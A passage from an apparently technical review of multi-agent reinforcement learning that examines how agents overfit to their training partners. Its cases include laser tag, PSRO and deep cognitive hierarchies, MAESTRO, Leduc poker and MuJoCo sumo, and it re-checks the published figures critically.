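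Measuring the drop with R₋ also makes the trend look steeper. The loss in tags per episode rises from 10.41 on small2 to 14.00 on small3, but only to 14.44 on small4. R₋ still rises by 0.11 between small3 and small4, mostly because training partners score less on small4, so a similar loss is a larger share of their total. There is good evidence that the drop is larger on small4 than on small2, but only weak evidence that visibility is the cause. Training agents on small4 with a view of the whole map, and on small2 with a view of only a few cells, could separate the effect of visibility from that of other differences between the maps.

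### What habits might the players share?

Lanctot and colleagues did not test which habits matter in laser tag, so the following are hypotheses.

The most obvious possible explanation for the lower scores with strangers is that a shooter may learn which way its partner usually goes from each spawn point after a teleport, and aim down that corridor before the partner appears. The beam would then miss a stranger that takes another route.

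Players who train together could also settle on a part of the map where they usually meet, while players who trained separately may have no such place in common. Since a player loses no points when tagged, hurrying back to a regular meeting place can be worthwhile even for a player that often gets shot there. This could explain why four pairs on small4 averaged less than one tag in 1,000 steps. Two players could easily miss each other for that long if each waited in a different part of the map, but it's hard to see how they could if both were actively searching.

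A third possibility is that one player searches while the other waits. The searcher would do well with almost any partner, but the waiting player would need one that comes to it. Run 3 on small2 fits this description if player 1 searches and player 2 waits. It is unknown whether the agents behaved this way, but a plot of where each player spent its time would probably show whether they did.

The closest recent parallel is a game of tag in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), where two chasers have to catch a runner. The researchers first trained the runners separately, then trained each pair of chasers against one fixed runner using an independent version of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The chasers could do very well with the teammate and runner they had trained with, but did much worse when either changed.

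The paper gives three reasons: the chasers had adapted to one runner, they had developed conventions with one teammate, and some were free-riding, leaving the work to the other chaser. A free-rider can belong to a very successful pair and still do badly with most other teammates, as player 2 from run 3 does on small2. The chasers share a goal, though, whereas each laser tag player scores only from its own tags, so a laser tag player that did nothing would score nothing.

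### Unfamiliar situations

An agent may also do worse with a stranger because the stranger brings it into situations it never saw in training. This could happen even if the agent had no special understanding with its original partner.

This was the main problem in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that many researchers use to test how agents work with new partners. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added situations that might arise with an unknown partner to the agents' training. They concluded that most failures with new partners came from poor coverage of such situations and few from harder coordination problems. They then designed a new version of the game in which broad coverage is not enough.

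Laser tag players start at random spawn points and return to one after every tag, which adds some variety, but the rest of an episode depends on how the two players move. If the training partner always goes to the north of the map, an agent may get little practice at fighting in the south. A larger map contains more situations that an agent has rarely practiced, which would also explain why the drop is larger on small4.

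The matrices don't show whether runs 0 and 2 on small4 do well together because they share a convention or because both have practised in the same parts of the map. To find out, one could adapt the method of Gessler and colleagues by recording positions from games between strangers and starting some training episodes from them, while each agent continues to train only with its own partner. If the drop disappeared, poor coverage would be the main cause. If it stayed about the same, shared habits would be the more likely explanation.

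Agents from separate training runs can score well together on these maps. Agents that trained against a mixture of opponents lost far less of their score when they met agents from other runs.

### Other algorithms and replications

Lanctot and colleagues saw similar effects with DQN, an older algorithm that learns to predict how much reward each action will bring. Their appendix links to four videos of DQN agents. For each of the small2 and small3 maps, one video shows a pair that trained together and another shows a pair that trained separately. The paper gives no scores for DQN, and four videos are too few to show whether these games were typical. Still, a similar effect with a second algorithm makes it less likely that the drop comes from a peculiarity of Reactor.

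Nobody seems to have published a replication of the 2017 matrices under the same rules. *MAESTRO* (2023) describes a later LaserTag modelled partly on the earlier one, but the shooter gains 1 point and the target loses 1. The combined score is therefore always zero, so the 2017 measure could not show a drop. The later game also differs in that players see only a 5 × 5 area in front of them and the episode restarts after every tag.

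*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* includes a tournament in this later game, using ten seeds, between agents trained with MAESTRO and agents trained with six other methods. The results can show which method produces stronger players, but they don't measure how much worse an agent scores against an agent from another run of its own method.

A replication should now be fairly easy to set up, since OpenSpiel, a free software library for research on games, lists a laser tag game with beams and a limited view in its *Available games* catalogue. Anyone using it would need to check that the maps, view and scoring match those used in 2017. It would also be worth recording each player's tags separately and doing many more than five training runs.

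## Laser tag agents trained against many opponents

The laser tag agents that scored so much less against agents from other training runs had each trained with a single opponent. When Lanctot and colleagues instead trained agents against a mixture of opponents, the loss in score on the largest map fell from 71.7% to 15.0%. All the opponents in the mixture still came from the agent's own training run.

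### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues call their general method policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, and PSRO uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate one. For two players, it works as follows:

1. Give each player a set containing one policy, which chooses its actions at random.
2. Play every policy of player 1 against every policy of player 2 and record the average payoffs in a table.
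3. Use the table to compute a mixture for each player, which is a probability for each policy in that player's set.
4. Train a new policy for each player. Before every episode, draw an opponent from the other player's mixture. Only the new policy learns.
5. Add the new policies to the sets, play the pairings missing from the table, and return to step 3.

The opponents in step 4 don't change, so the new policy learns in an environment with fixed rules, which independent learners never have. It also isn't told which opponent it has drawn. To score well, it must either play in a way that works against all of them or figure out during the episode which one it is facing.

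For example, suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock, and step 3 picks an equilibrium of the table. The best response to rock is paper, so each set becomes rock and paper. With only those two moves, the equilibrium is to always play paper. The best response to paper is scissors, so each set now has all three moves, and the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can gain anything against that mixture, so the process can stop.

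PSRO is still in use. *COvolve* (2026) applies it to a zero-sum game between policies and the environments that challenge them, both written by language models.

### Older algorithms as special cases

Step 3 does not specify how to compute the mixture, and several older algorithms correspond to particular ways of computing it. Lanctot and colleagues allow the mixture to include the opponent's newest policy while that policy is still learning.

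| Algorithm | What each new policy trains against |
|---|---|
| Independent learning | Only the opponent's policy that is still learning |
| Iterated best response | Only the opponent's most recent finished policy |
| Fictitious play | All the opponent's finished policies, equally often |
| Double oracle | An equilibrium of the current payoff table |

In rock-paper-scissors, iterated best response cycles forever from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Fictitious play does better but can waste a round of training on a policy it already has. After learning rock and paper, for example, it trains against an equal mix of the two, and the best response to that mix is paper again.

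The worked example uses double oracle. The algorithm stops when neither player's best response improves on their current mixture, which means the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. In a finite game it must eventually stop, because there are only finitely many strategies to add. In *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of the method, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that this guarantee is less useful in practice, because the algorithm may have to add every strategy in the game, and the mixture can become more exploitable along the way, in the worst case until the last round.

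Lanctot and colleagues had another reason not to train only against an equilibrium of the table. A general-sum game may have several equilibria, and a policy trained against one can overfit to it. Even in a zero-sum game, the policy never practises in situations that equilibrium play doesn't reach.

They solve this by giving every policy a minimum probability of γ/(K + 1), where K is the number of trained policies and the extra one is the random policy. With ten trained policies and γ = 0.4, each policy appears in at least 3.6% of episodes.

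They tried three ways of computing the mixture, including a new one called projected replicator dynamics. The idea comes from biology, where types that do better than average become more common. If x is player 1's mixture, y is player 2's and A is player 1's payoff table, the probability of policy k changes at the rate

dx_k/dt = x_k[(Ay)_k − xᵀAy]

The first term in the brackets is policy k's average payoff against player 2's mixture, and the second is the average payoff of player 1's whole mixture. The program takes small steps in this direction, and whenever a probability falls below the minimum, the program moves to the nearest mixture with no probability below the minimum.

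### Deep cognitive hierarchies

PSRO is slow because its rounds must run one after another, and every new policy learns from scratch how to move and aim. For laser tag, Lanctot and colleagues used a parallel version called deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH). The name refers to a model from behavioural economics in which people at each level of reasoning respond to a mixture of the levels below.

The experimenter chooses the number of levels in advance. Level 0 policies play at random. Each player has one policy at each higher level, and all of these policies train at the same time. A level 4 policy, for example, trains against a mixture of the opponent's policies from level 4 and below. Each training process regularly saves its policy to a shared disk and loads recent copies of the other policies.

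Each process estimates how well the policies score from a sample of games and adjusts its mixture as results come in, instead of storing the full payoff table. This saves a lot of memory when there are many players. With ten policies per player, the full table has 100 cells for two players and 10,000 for four.

DCH is less accurate because each policy trains against slightly outdated copies of opponents that are still changing. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, found that DCH almost never came close to an equilibrium in small random zero-sum games, because small changes at the early levels kept disturbing the levels above. It converged when they gradually reduced the learning rate, but sometimes slowly. Their version waits until the lowest level still in training stops improving, then freezes it and starts a new level at the top.

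### Results in laser tag

The laser tag agents had ten levels, so each run trained 20 policies, while a run of independent learners trained two. In the tests, each player used the mixture from its top level. "Training partners" are two mixtures from the same run, and "strangers" are two from different runs.

| Game and map | Training partners | Strangers | R₋ from these means | R₋ as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
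| Laser tag, small2 | 28.20 | 26.63 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| Laser tag, small3 | 27.00 | 23.45 | 0.131 | 0.082 |
| Laser tag, small4 | 18.72 | 15.90 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| Gathering, field | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Pathfinding, merge | 90.15 | 91.49 | −0.015 | below 0 |

Rounding explains the small differences between the last two columns, but not the one for small3. The printed means for small3 give an R₋ of 0.131, not the printed 0.082. The independent learners' figures for this map don't match either, so it is best not to rely on small3 for exact comparisons.

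Lanctot and colleagues report that DCH reduced the drop by 28.7%, 54.3% and 56.7% on the three maps. These figures are percentage points, found by subtracting one R₋ from the other (34.2 − 5.5 = 28.7 on small2). As a share of the original drop, the reduction was roughly four fifths on every map: 84% on small2, 79% on small4, and on small3 either 87% using the printed values of R₋ or 78% using the means. Lanctot and colleagues also say that the reduction grows with map size. This is true in percentage points, but only because independent learners had larger drops on the larger maps.

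R₋ would also fall if training partners did worse, so we need to check the scores too. On small4, training partners scored 18.72 with DCH and 20.15 as independent learners, a loss of 7%. Strangers scored 15.90 with DCH, 2.8 times the 5.71 they scored as independent learners. They made a tag about every 63 steps instead of every 175. An agent on small4 would therefore get a higher combined score from DCH if more than about one in eight of its opponents were strangers. On small2, where strangers had less trouble to begin with, the figure is about one in four.

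Small3 had no such trade-off. DCH agents scored higher than independent learners both with strangers (23.45 compared with 9.06) and with training partners (27.00 compared with 23.06). Unless one of these means is the misprint, independent learners on this map had not learned to do as well as possible even with their own partners.

In the two games without tagging, independent learners had almost no cross-play drop. DCH lowered scores in both, by about 5% in gathering and, in pathfinding, by 17% between training partners and 14% between agents that had not trained together. This may be because the minimum probability keeps weak policies in the mixture, including the random one. In pathfinding, neither player scores until both arrive, so a partner that moves at random would greatly reduce both players' scores.

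### Why did strangers do better?

Training against varied opponents should make it harder for an agent to rely on one opponent's habits, and should also lead it to visit more of the map. Either effect would make the agent better in general.

But the scores could also have improved because separate runs became more alike. Every run starts from the same random policy at level 0, so the level 1 policies in different runs all learn partly against the same opponent and may end up playing in much the same way. Each later level builds on the one before it. Two DCH agents could then score well together because they play alike, and still do badly against an agent from another training program. Pairing DCH agents with independent learners from other runs would test this. If the combined score stayed high, the DCH agents would have learned something more general.

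Averaging over a mixture of policies is not the main reason for the improvement, since a single network could achieve most of it alone. Each run's score averages over many pairs of policies, which could hide poor results between particular policies. But when Lanctot and colleagues used only the level 10 policy in laser tag, R₋ was still far below the values for independent learners, at 0.147 on small2, 0.27 on small3 and 0.118 on small4.

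Lanctot and colleagues write that the top policy's values are larger than the full mixture's, and that this shows the mixture's importance. The top policy's values are larger on small2 and small3, but on small4 its value is 0.118, lower than the mixture's 0.150. With few runs per map, the difference on small4 could easily be noise, and so could the differences on the other two maps. The evidence that agents need the mixture during play, and not just during training, is mixed.

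Most of the benefit also came from the first few levels. On small4, R₋ was 0.246 for level 3, 0.156 for level 5 and 0.150 for level 10, compared with 0.717 for independent learners. Level 3 therefore reduced R₋ by 47 percentage points, and level 10 reduced it by 57. (The paper prints 44 for level 3, which doesn't match its own values of R₋.) Going from five levels to ten made almost no difference, so a handful of different opponents seems to be enough on this map.

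### Good results against fixed opponents in poker

Exploitability is impractical to calculate in laser tag but practical in Leduc poker, which uses a deck of two suits with three cards each. Each player puts in one chip and receives a private card. The players have one round of betting before a shared card is revealed and another after.

Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and DCH with neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method that trains one network to find a best response and a second to imitate the agent's average past behaviour. They measured NashConv and tested the agents against fixed opponents. One played at random. Another used a strategy computed with 500 rounds of counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard algorithm for solving poker games. A third always chose that strategy's most likely action.

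PSRO and DCH became less exploitable faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up with the lowest exploitability. However, PSRO and DCH won more against the fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO and DCH agents learned to recognise and exploit an opponent's mistakes during play, since each new policy is trained to do this, while neural fictitious self-play learned a safer average strategy. The best settings for the two goals also differed. In DCH, a γ of 0.4 gave the lowest NashConv and 0.1 gave the best results against fixed opponents.

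So even within one game, an agent can be better against a range of opponents and also easier for a trained adversary to beat.

More recent evidence suggests that PSRO has no special advantage on exploitability. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared algorithms in five zero-sum games that were small enough to calculate exploitability exactly but far larger than Leduc. Over about 7,000 training runs, neither PSRO nor neural fictitious self-play outperformed well-tuned general-purpose methods such as PPO in self-play. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons ran these simpler methods with poor settings, such as too little incentive to keep their actions random.

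Their study didn't measure cross-play, and laser tag under the 2017 rules isn't zero-sum. But the study raises the possibility that better settings would have reduced the independent learners' drop without a population of opponents. The 2017 experiments can't rule this out because they compared DCH with only one set of results for independent learners on each map.

### Varying the map and the opponent together

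DCH varies the opponents but not the map. *MAESTRO* varies both, because an opponent's difficulty can depend on the map. For example, an opponent that attacks head-on may be most dangerous in an empty room, while a defensive one may be most dangerous in a maze. Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes the same experiments and explains the reasoning in more detail.

MAESTRO chooses training episodes by regret, which is how much better the best possible player would have done than the agent on the same map against the same opponent. Regret is low when an episode is too easy, because the agent already does about as well as possible, and when it is impossible, because no player could do better. It is highest when the agent does badly at something it could learn to do well.

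The paper illustrates the need to choose map and opponent together with this table of regrets:

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

The agent has the most to learn from opponent A on map 1, where its regret is 0.6. A program that chose the map and the opponent separately, each by highest average regret, would pick map 3 and opponent C, where the agent's regret is only 0.4.

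During training, MAESTRO keeps frozen past versions of the agent as opponents and stores a list of the highest-regret maps for each one. It spreads 10% of episodes evenly over all past versions and uses the rest for the version whose list contains the map with the highest regret. Half the time, the agent plays a map from that opponent's list and learns from the result. Otherwise it plays a new random map without learning from it, and MAESTRO uses the result to estimate the map's regret and decide whether to add it to the list.

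Nobody knows how well the best possible player would do, so the program estimates regret. In laser tag, it takes the agent's highest score so far on the map and subtracts the average score the agent's network predicts during the episode. A map where the agent has won once but its network usually predicts a loss therefore gets a high estimate.

MAESTRO is related to PSRO, but it improves one policy throughout training instead of training a new one each round. As in DCH, all the opponents come from the agent's own training run.

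### Rules and payoffs in the later games

MAESTRO's laser tag is zero-sum, unlike the 2017 game, and the first tag ends the episode. If time runs out, neither player scores. The training maps are square grids between 5 and 15 cells wide, with walls in up to half of the cells. Each agent can turn, step forward, shoot or do nothing.

Under these payoffs, a tagged player loses a point, so two players can no longer both gain by regularly meeting in the same place, and hiding behind a wall or staying out of long corridors becomes more valuable. A low score now means that an agent loses to its opponents rather than that it rarely meets them.

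The second game is a car race on a track divided into n tiles. The first car to reach a tile gets 1000/n points and the second gets 500/n. Each car also loses 0.1 points per time step, and during training it loses extra points for driving on grass or backwards. The cars can push and block each other.

The paper presents its method for two-player zero-sum games, but these race payoffs are not constant-sum. Two cars earn almost 1,500 points between them before penalties if one leads all the way and the other follows closely, but 1,000 if the second car never leaves the start. A car can therefore earn a high score largely by driving well on its own, as a player in gathering can by finding apples. The experimenters also count the car with the higher score as the winner. Win rates are constant-sum, so they measure competitive skill better here.

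### Round-robin tournaments

The experimenters compared MAESTRO with six other methods, each pairing one of two ways of choosing maps with one of three ways of choosing opponents. The maps were either random or selected for high regret. The opponents came from self-play with the current agent, fictitious self-play or prioritized fictitious self-play. All seven methods used PPO.

Each method had ten runs in laser tag and five in car racing. A laser tag run took about a week and about a billion steps of play, while a racing run took about 15 days.

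The agents then played on maps that none of them had seen, including 13 laser tag maps designed by people and 21 tracks based on Formula 1 circuits. For each pair of methods, every run of one method played every run of the other. In laser tag, 100 pairings of runs played five episodes on each of the 13 maps, or 6,500 episodes.

MAESTRO had the highest average score against the other methods in both laser tag and car racing. In laser tag, the self-play methods led early in training, but MAESTRO soon overtook them. In car racing, MAESTRO also beat each of the other methods individually across the tracks and spent less time on the grass. The shorter time on the grass suggests that part of its advantage was better driving, which has little to do with the opponent.

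Two variants of MAESTRO help separate the effect of opponents from the effect of maps. One chose opponents at random, and the other chose them by how often the agent beat them. Both learned more slowly and ended up weaker than the full version, so the choice of opponent seems to matter even when the maps vary.

### Specialists on their own maps

MAESTRO agents also played against specialists that had trained for the same number of updates, but only on the map used for the test. They played on four laser tag maps and three race tracks that the MAESTRO agents had not seen before. The MAESTRO agents still beat the specialists on average in both games.

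This is fairly strong evidence that practice on one map produced narrow skills, since a specialist knew its map well and should have had a clear advantage there. The paper links the result to the overfitting to opponents that Lanctot and colleagues found. But the specialists could also have lost because training on many maps gives an agent more varied practice at basic skills such as searching and aiming, which would help against any opponent. To separate the two explanations, one could train specialists on a single map against MAESTRO's varied opponents and see whether they still lost.

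### Tournaments and same-run comparisons

In a tournament between methods, agents face only opponents they did not train with. They can't benefit from habits shared with a training partner, so a high rank is evidence that an agent plays well against unfamiliar opponents. R₋ can't show this because it doesn't measure how well the agents play. In pathfinding, DCH had an R₋ below zero, yet its agents scored 14% less than independent learners did when each played with agents they had not trained with.

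But the agents never play their own training partners. The method that does best in a tournament could therefore still produce agents that rely heavily on habits from their own training runs, if the other methods' agents are weaker or rely on such habits even more.

A rank also depends on which agents take part. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock averages a third of a point per game against two scissors players and one paper player. If two more paper players join, the average falls to −0.2, although the first player still always chooses rock. Rudolph and colleagues criticise comparisons between algorithms for this reason, and add that researchers rarely use the same opponents, so results from different papers can't be combined. MAESTRO's win in car racing is less open to this criticism, because it beat every other method individually.

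R₋ can't measure a drop in the zero-sum laser tag game, but individual results between runs of the same method could still show whether an agent's success depends on whom it plays as well as on how strong it is. One could give each agent a single strength rating, predict each result from the difference between the two agents' ratings, and check whether the real results differ from the predictions by more than chance would explain.

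## Simulated wrestlers and penalty takers in MuJoCo

Bansal and colleagues reported that their simulated robots overfitted to their opponents, but they did not publish a cross-play matrix or say how large the drop was. Their evidence is indirect and comes mostly from matches between wrestlers that had trained with different sets of opponents. They also found signs that wrestling had taught the robots to keep their balance, which is a general skill.

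### Four games and two bodies

MuJoCo is a physics simulator that calculates how jointed bodies move when motors, gravity and collisions act on them. An agent controls the motors in its own body, so it has to learn to stand and move before it can compete. Bansal and colleagues used two bodies, an ant and a humanoid. The ant has four legs and 8 motorised joints. The humanoid has 17 motorised joints and falls over easily.

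In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face, and each has a goal behind the other. You Shall Not Pass has the same layout, but one agent runs and the other only has to block it. Sumo takes place in a round ring, and Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. Humanoids play all four games, while ants play only Run to Goal and Sumo in the released code, OpenAI's *Competitive Multi-Agent Environments* (2017).

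| Game | Outcome | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | One agent reaches its goal first | Winner 1,000, loser −1,000 |
| Run to Goal | Neither reaches its goal | −1,000 each |
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner gets past | Runner 1,000, blocker −1,000 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner fails, blocker still standing | Blocker 1,000, runner −1,000 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner fails, blocker has fallen | Blocker 0, runner −1,000 |
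| Sumo | One agent knocks the other down or out of the ring | Winner 1,000, loser −1,000 |
| Sumo | Draw | −1,000 each |
| Kick and Defend | Goal | Kicker 1,000, defender −1,000 |
| Kick and Defend | Successful defence | Defender 1,000, plus 500 for touching the ball and 500 for still standing; kicker −1,000 |

Each game has at least one outcome where the payoffs don't cancel, so none of them is strictly zero-sum as trained. In sumo, a draw costs an agent as much as a defeat. An agent that wins a share w of its games therefore averages

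1000w − 1000(1 − w) = 2000w − 1000

points per game. Its reward depends only on how often it wins, and it gains nothing by holding out for a draw. The two agents' combined reward is 0 whenever someone wins and −2,000 whenever they draw. A matrix of combined rewards, like the one for laser tag, would therefore show only how often each pair drew. And as in laser tag, a drop against strangers wouldn't prove that any run had missed an equilibrium.

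For roughly the first 10–15% of training, the agents also received a reward at every step for basic skills, because an agent that can't stand will almost never win by chance. In sumo, this reward was higher when the wrestler stayed upright and close to the centre of the ring. The reward was gradually reduced to zero, after which only the payoffs in the table counted.

### A reported drop without a number

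Bansal and colleagues report in only a few sentences that, after very long training, policies did not carry over to opponents from other seeds. They add that win rates rose and fell during training as agents adapted to changes in their opponents. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a blog post about the same work, states more strongly that the agents had learned to counter specific opponents and "would fail when facing new ones".

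Neither account includes a win rate against opponents from other seeds, so we don't know how large the drop was or which games it affected. The rising and falling win rates are weak evidence of a drop because they come from games within a run. Two agents that keep adjusting to each other would produce this pattern whether or not either would lose to an opponent from another seed.

One pair of penalty players probably hid each other's weaknesses. When Bansal and colleagues kept the reward for basic skills throughout training, the defender learned to stay on its feet but not to defend, and the kicker learned to carry the ball to the goal instead of kicking it. Defenders from the normal training program easily beat this kicker, which had probably never needed a better method because its training opponent barely defended. But the two programs used different rewards, so this isn't a drop between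 runs that differ only in their random seed.

Kickers also overfit if the ball and players always started in the same places, learning to shoot only from there. But they didn't learn to kick at all if the starting places varied a lot from the beginning of training. Bansal and colleagues solved this by starting with a little variation and increasing it during training.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) did publish cross-seed matrices for MuJoCo robots in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, but for a different kind of contest. One agent controlled a robot that had to move forward. An adversary added its own commands to the robot's motors, at up to a quarter of the agent's maximum strength. The adversary's reward was the negative of the agent's, so this game was zero-sum.

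Agents trained with one adversary scored well against it and very badly against adversaries from other seeds. At least one of those runs was therefore not at equilibrium. Agents trained with three adversaries did well against adversaries from any seed. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind at it from the side. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north and may topple when the wind stops. With several adversaries, it has to be ready for wind from either side.

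This is good evidence that a learner in MuJoCo can depend heavily on one opponent. It doesn't show how large the drop was in sumo, where both players have bodies and can attack in much more varied ways.

### Three wrestlers in one pool

Bansal and colleagues also used several opponents to reduce overfitting. They trained a pool of policies together and drew each policy's opponents at random from the whole pool, including old versions. In a symmetric game such as sumo, a policy could play against itself. The policies started from different random weights, and nothing else was done to make them differ. All of them kept learning throughout, whereas policy-space response oracles freeze each policy before adding the next.

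To test the idea in sumo, they trained one pool of three policies and, separately, three ordinary self-play runs of one policy each. From each group of three, they took the policy with the highest average training reward over the last 500 iterations (rounds of play followed by an update). These two policies then played each other, with 800 games for each win rate. The pool's policy did significantly better with the humanoid body, and the two were about equal with the ant body.

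The humanoid result shows that the pool-trained wrestler could beat an unfamiliar opponent. But the solo-trained wrestler may have lost either because it relied on its training opponents' habits or because it was worse at sumo. Bansal and colleagues partly favour the second explanation, writing that solo runs sometimes get stuck with poor behaviour and that pools seem less prone to this. To measure overfitting, they would have had to compare the same solo policies' results against familiar and unfamiliar opponents of similar strength.

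The method of choosing the two wrestlers also favoured the pool. Policies in a pool earn much of their training reward against each other, so the one with the highest reward is probably the best of the three. A solo policy earns its reward only against its own past versions, so a high reward may mean that it is improving fast or that those versions were easy to beat. The reward therefore can't be used to identify which of the three solo runs produced the strongest wrestler.

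At worst, Bansal and colleagues compared the best of three pool policies with a solo policy picked more or less at random. The pool's wrestler would then be the stronger one three times out of four, even if training in a pool made no difference. This advantage would be large for humanoids if some of their runs are much better than others, and small for ants if their runs are all about equally good. Selection alone could therefore produce the pattern they found. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this problem when choosing their training settings by comparing them on a separate set of tasks, because they noted that a high reward may only reflect a weak adversary. In sumo, playing all three pool policies against all three solo policies would have removed the need to choose.

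Extra training data is another possible explanation. The chosen pool wrestler benefited from the training of all three policies, because the other two were its opponents and improved along with it, while the chosen solo wrestler gained nothing from the other two solo runs. Bansal and colleagues don't report whether each policy in the pool played as many games as each solo policy. However, Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total number of training steps the same with one adversary and with three, and three adversaries still worked much better, so a variety of opponents can help without extra training.

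### Why did the ants gain nothing?

Bansal and colleagues suspect that ants behave too similarly in different runs for a pool of opponents to make a difference. This is plausible, since three opponents that fight the same way are not much better than one. If they are right, ants should do about as well against opponents from other seeds as against their own, which a cross-play matrix could check.

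But the ant's body may matter more than any similarity between runs. Vinitsky and colleagues tested their robots in eight settings with unfamiliar friction. Training against three adversaries instead of one raised the average reward of the hopper, a one-legged robot, by 75%, from 913 to 1,598. The ant's reward rose by only 2%, from 3,206 to 3,272. The ant is hard to topple because it has four legs, so it may learn little from being pushed in more ways.

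Similarity can't fully explain the sumo results either, because the choice of opponents did affect the ants when those opponents were old versions from the same run.

### Recent opponents or the full history

Bansal and colleagues tested how far back in training a wrestler's opponents should come from. The program draws an opponent at random from the versions between δv and v, where v is the number of the latest iteration. At iteration 1,000, a δ of 0.8 gives opponents from iterations 800 to 1,000. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a δ of 1 as ordinary self-play against the latest version and a δ of 0 as fictitious self-play.

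They trained wrestlers with four values of δ and played them against each other. Each result is an average over 30 points in training, with 800 games at each point. The table shows each wrestler's average share of wins and losses against the other three. The remaining games were draws.

| Opponents during training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
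| Most recent fifth (δ = 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Most recent half (δ = 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Full history (δ = 0) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Training against only the latest version gave the lowest win rate with both bodies, though for ants the difference from the two middle settings was tiny. Humanoids won most often when they trained against the recent half of the history, and ants when they trained against all of it. Humanoids trained against the full history won more often than those trained against only the latest version, but lost just as often.

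Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random is still a decent opponent in a small ring, while a humanoid moving at random falls over within a few steps. A learner would then gain little from games against very early humanoids, and the scoring may have made those games harmful to training. According to Gleave and colleagues, a game in this version of sumo is a draw if a wrestler falls before its opponent has touched it. A learner that couldn't reach a collapsing opponent in time would therefore draw and lose 1,000 points, whatever it did.

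Results from a game without simulated bodies fit this explanation. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) used the same sampling rule in a game of ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with players able to remember the last three rounds. With only the latest opponent, the learner cycled. With the full history, each version tended to beat earlier ones and lose to later ones. With the most recent half of the history, it beat the opponents in that half and lost to versions just too old to be included, which Hernandez and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Dropping old opponents hurts the learner in this game because an early version that favours rock is as dangerous as a late one that does, whereas an early humanoid that can't stand poses no threat.

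However, Hernandez and colleagues point out that drawing opponents uniformly from the full history gives early versions far more games over a whole run, because they are available from the start. Correcting for this brought the cycling back.

More recent results for humanoids agree with part of the ranking. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, trained simulated humanoids to box. An agent that trained against its full history won 62% of its bouts with one that trained against only the latest version. In Bansal's sumo matches, the corresponding figure was 60%, excluding draws. The boxers learned to move from recordings of professionals and practised on a stationary target before they fought each other, so even their earliest opponents could stand. That should make old opponents more useful, but Yin and colleagues didn't test training against only the recent half of the history,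 so we can't tell whether that would still have been best.

The sumo matches also allow a rough version of the strength-rating check suggested for zero-sum laser tag. If we leave out draws, one rating per humanoid predicts the results of all six pairings to within four percentage points. For example, the wrestler that trained against the recent half won 82% of its decided games against each of the latest-only and full-history wrestlers. None of the four did unusually well or badly against a particular rival.

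This suggests that the four humanoids differed mainly in general strength. The test is weak, though, because it has only six results to fit, and averaging over 30 versions of each wrestler would hide most of the peculiar match-ups. Bansal and colleagues also appear to have trained only one wrestler per setting and body, so new seeds might change the order.

### Standing in the wind

Bansal and colleagues tested whether a humanoid trained in sumo could use its balance without an opponent. They placed it alone in the ring, set the inputs that normally described its opponent to zero, and pushed it with simulated wind, which it had not encountered in training. For comparison, they also pushed a humanoid that had trained alone to walk, using the same learning algorithm and type of network.

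Both had 50 steps without wind to steady themselves. Then a gust came every 50 steps and lost a tenth of its remaining force at each step, so it fell to half strength in about seven steps. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps. The table gives the average number of steps, over 200 episodes, before the robot fell or the wind pushed the wrestler out of the ring.

| Initial force of each gust | Sumo humanoid | Walking humanoid |
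|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

Not counting the calm steps, the wrestler lasted about 2.5 times as long as the walker at the weakest force and 1.6 times as long at the strongest. Even at the strongest force, the walker stayed up for an average of 45 steps after the first gust began, so OpenAI exaggerated when it wrote in its blog post that agents trained to walk "would fall over immediately".

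The wrestler clearly had some skill that didn't depend on its training partner, but it may not have needed competition to learn it. Early in training, the wrestler was rewarded for standing upright near the centre of the ring, which is almost exactly what the wind test requires. Opponents then shoved it for the rest of its training. The walker had learned to move forward and had never been pushed. It would be fairer to compare the wrestler with a humanoid that trained alone to stand still while random forces pushed it.

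A smaller difference was the direction of the wind, which pushed the wrestler towards or away from the centre of the ring and the walker forwards or backwards along its path. Bansal and colleagues don't report how long the walker trained, and they seem to have tested only one robot of each kind.

Even a perfect wind test would not show whether a humanoid had overfitted to its training opponents, because it doesn't measure how the humanoid responds when an opponent feints, steps aside or charges. A humanoid with excellent balance could still lose to a wrestler that used unfamiliar tactics.

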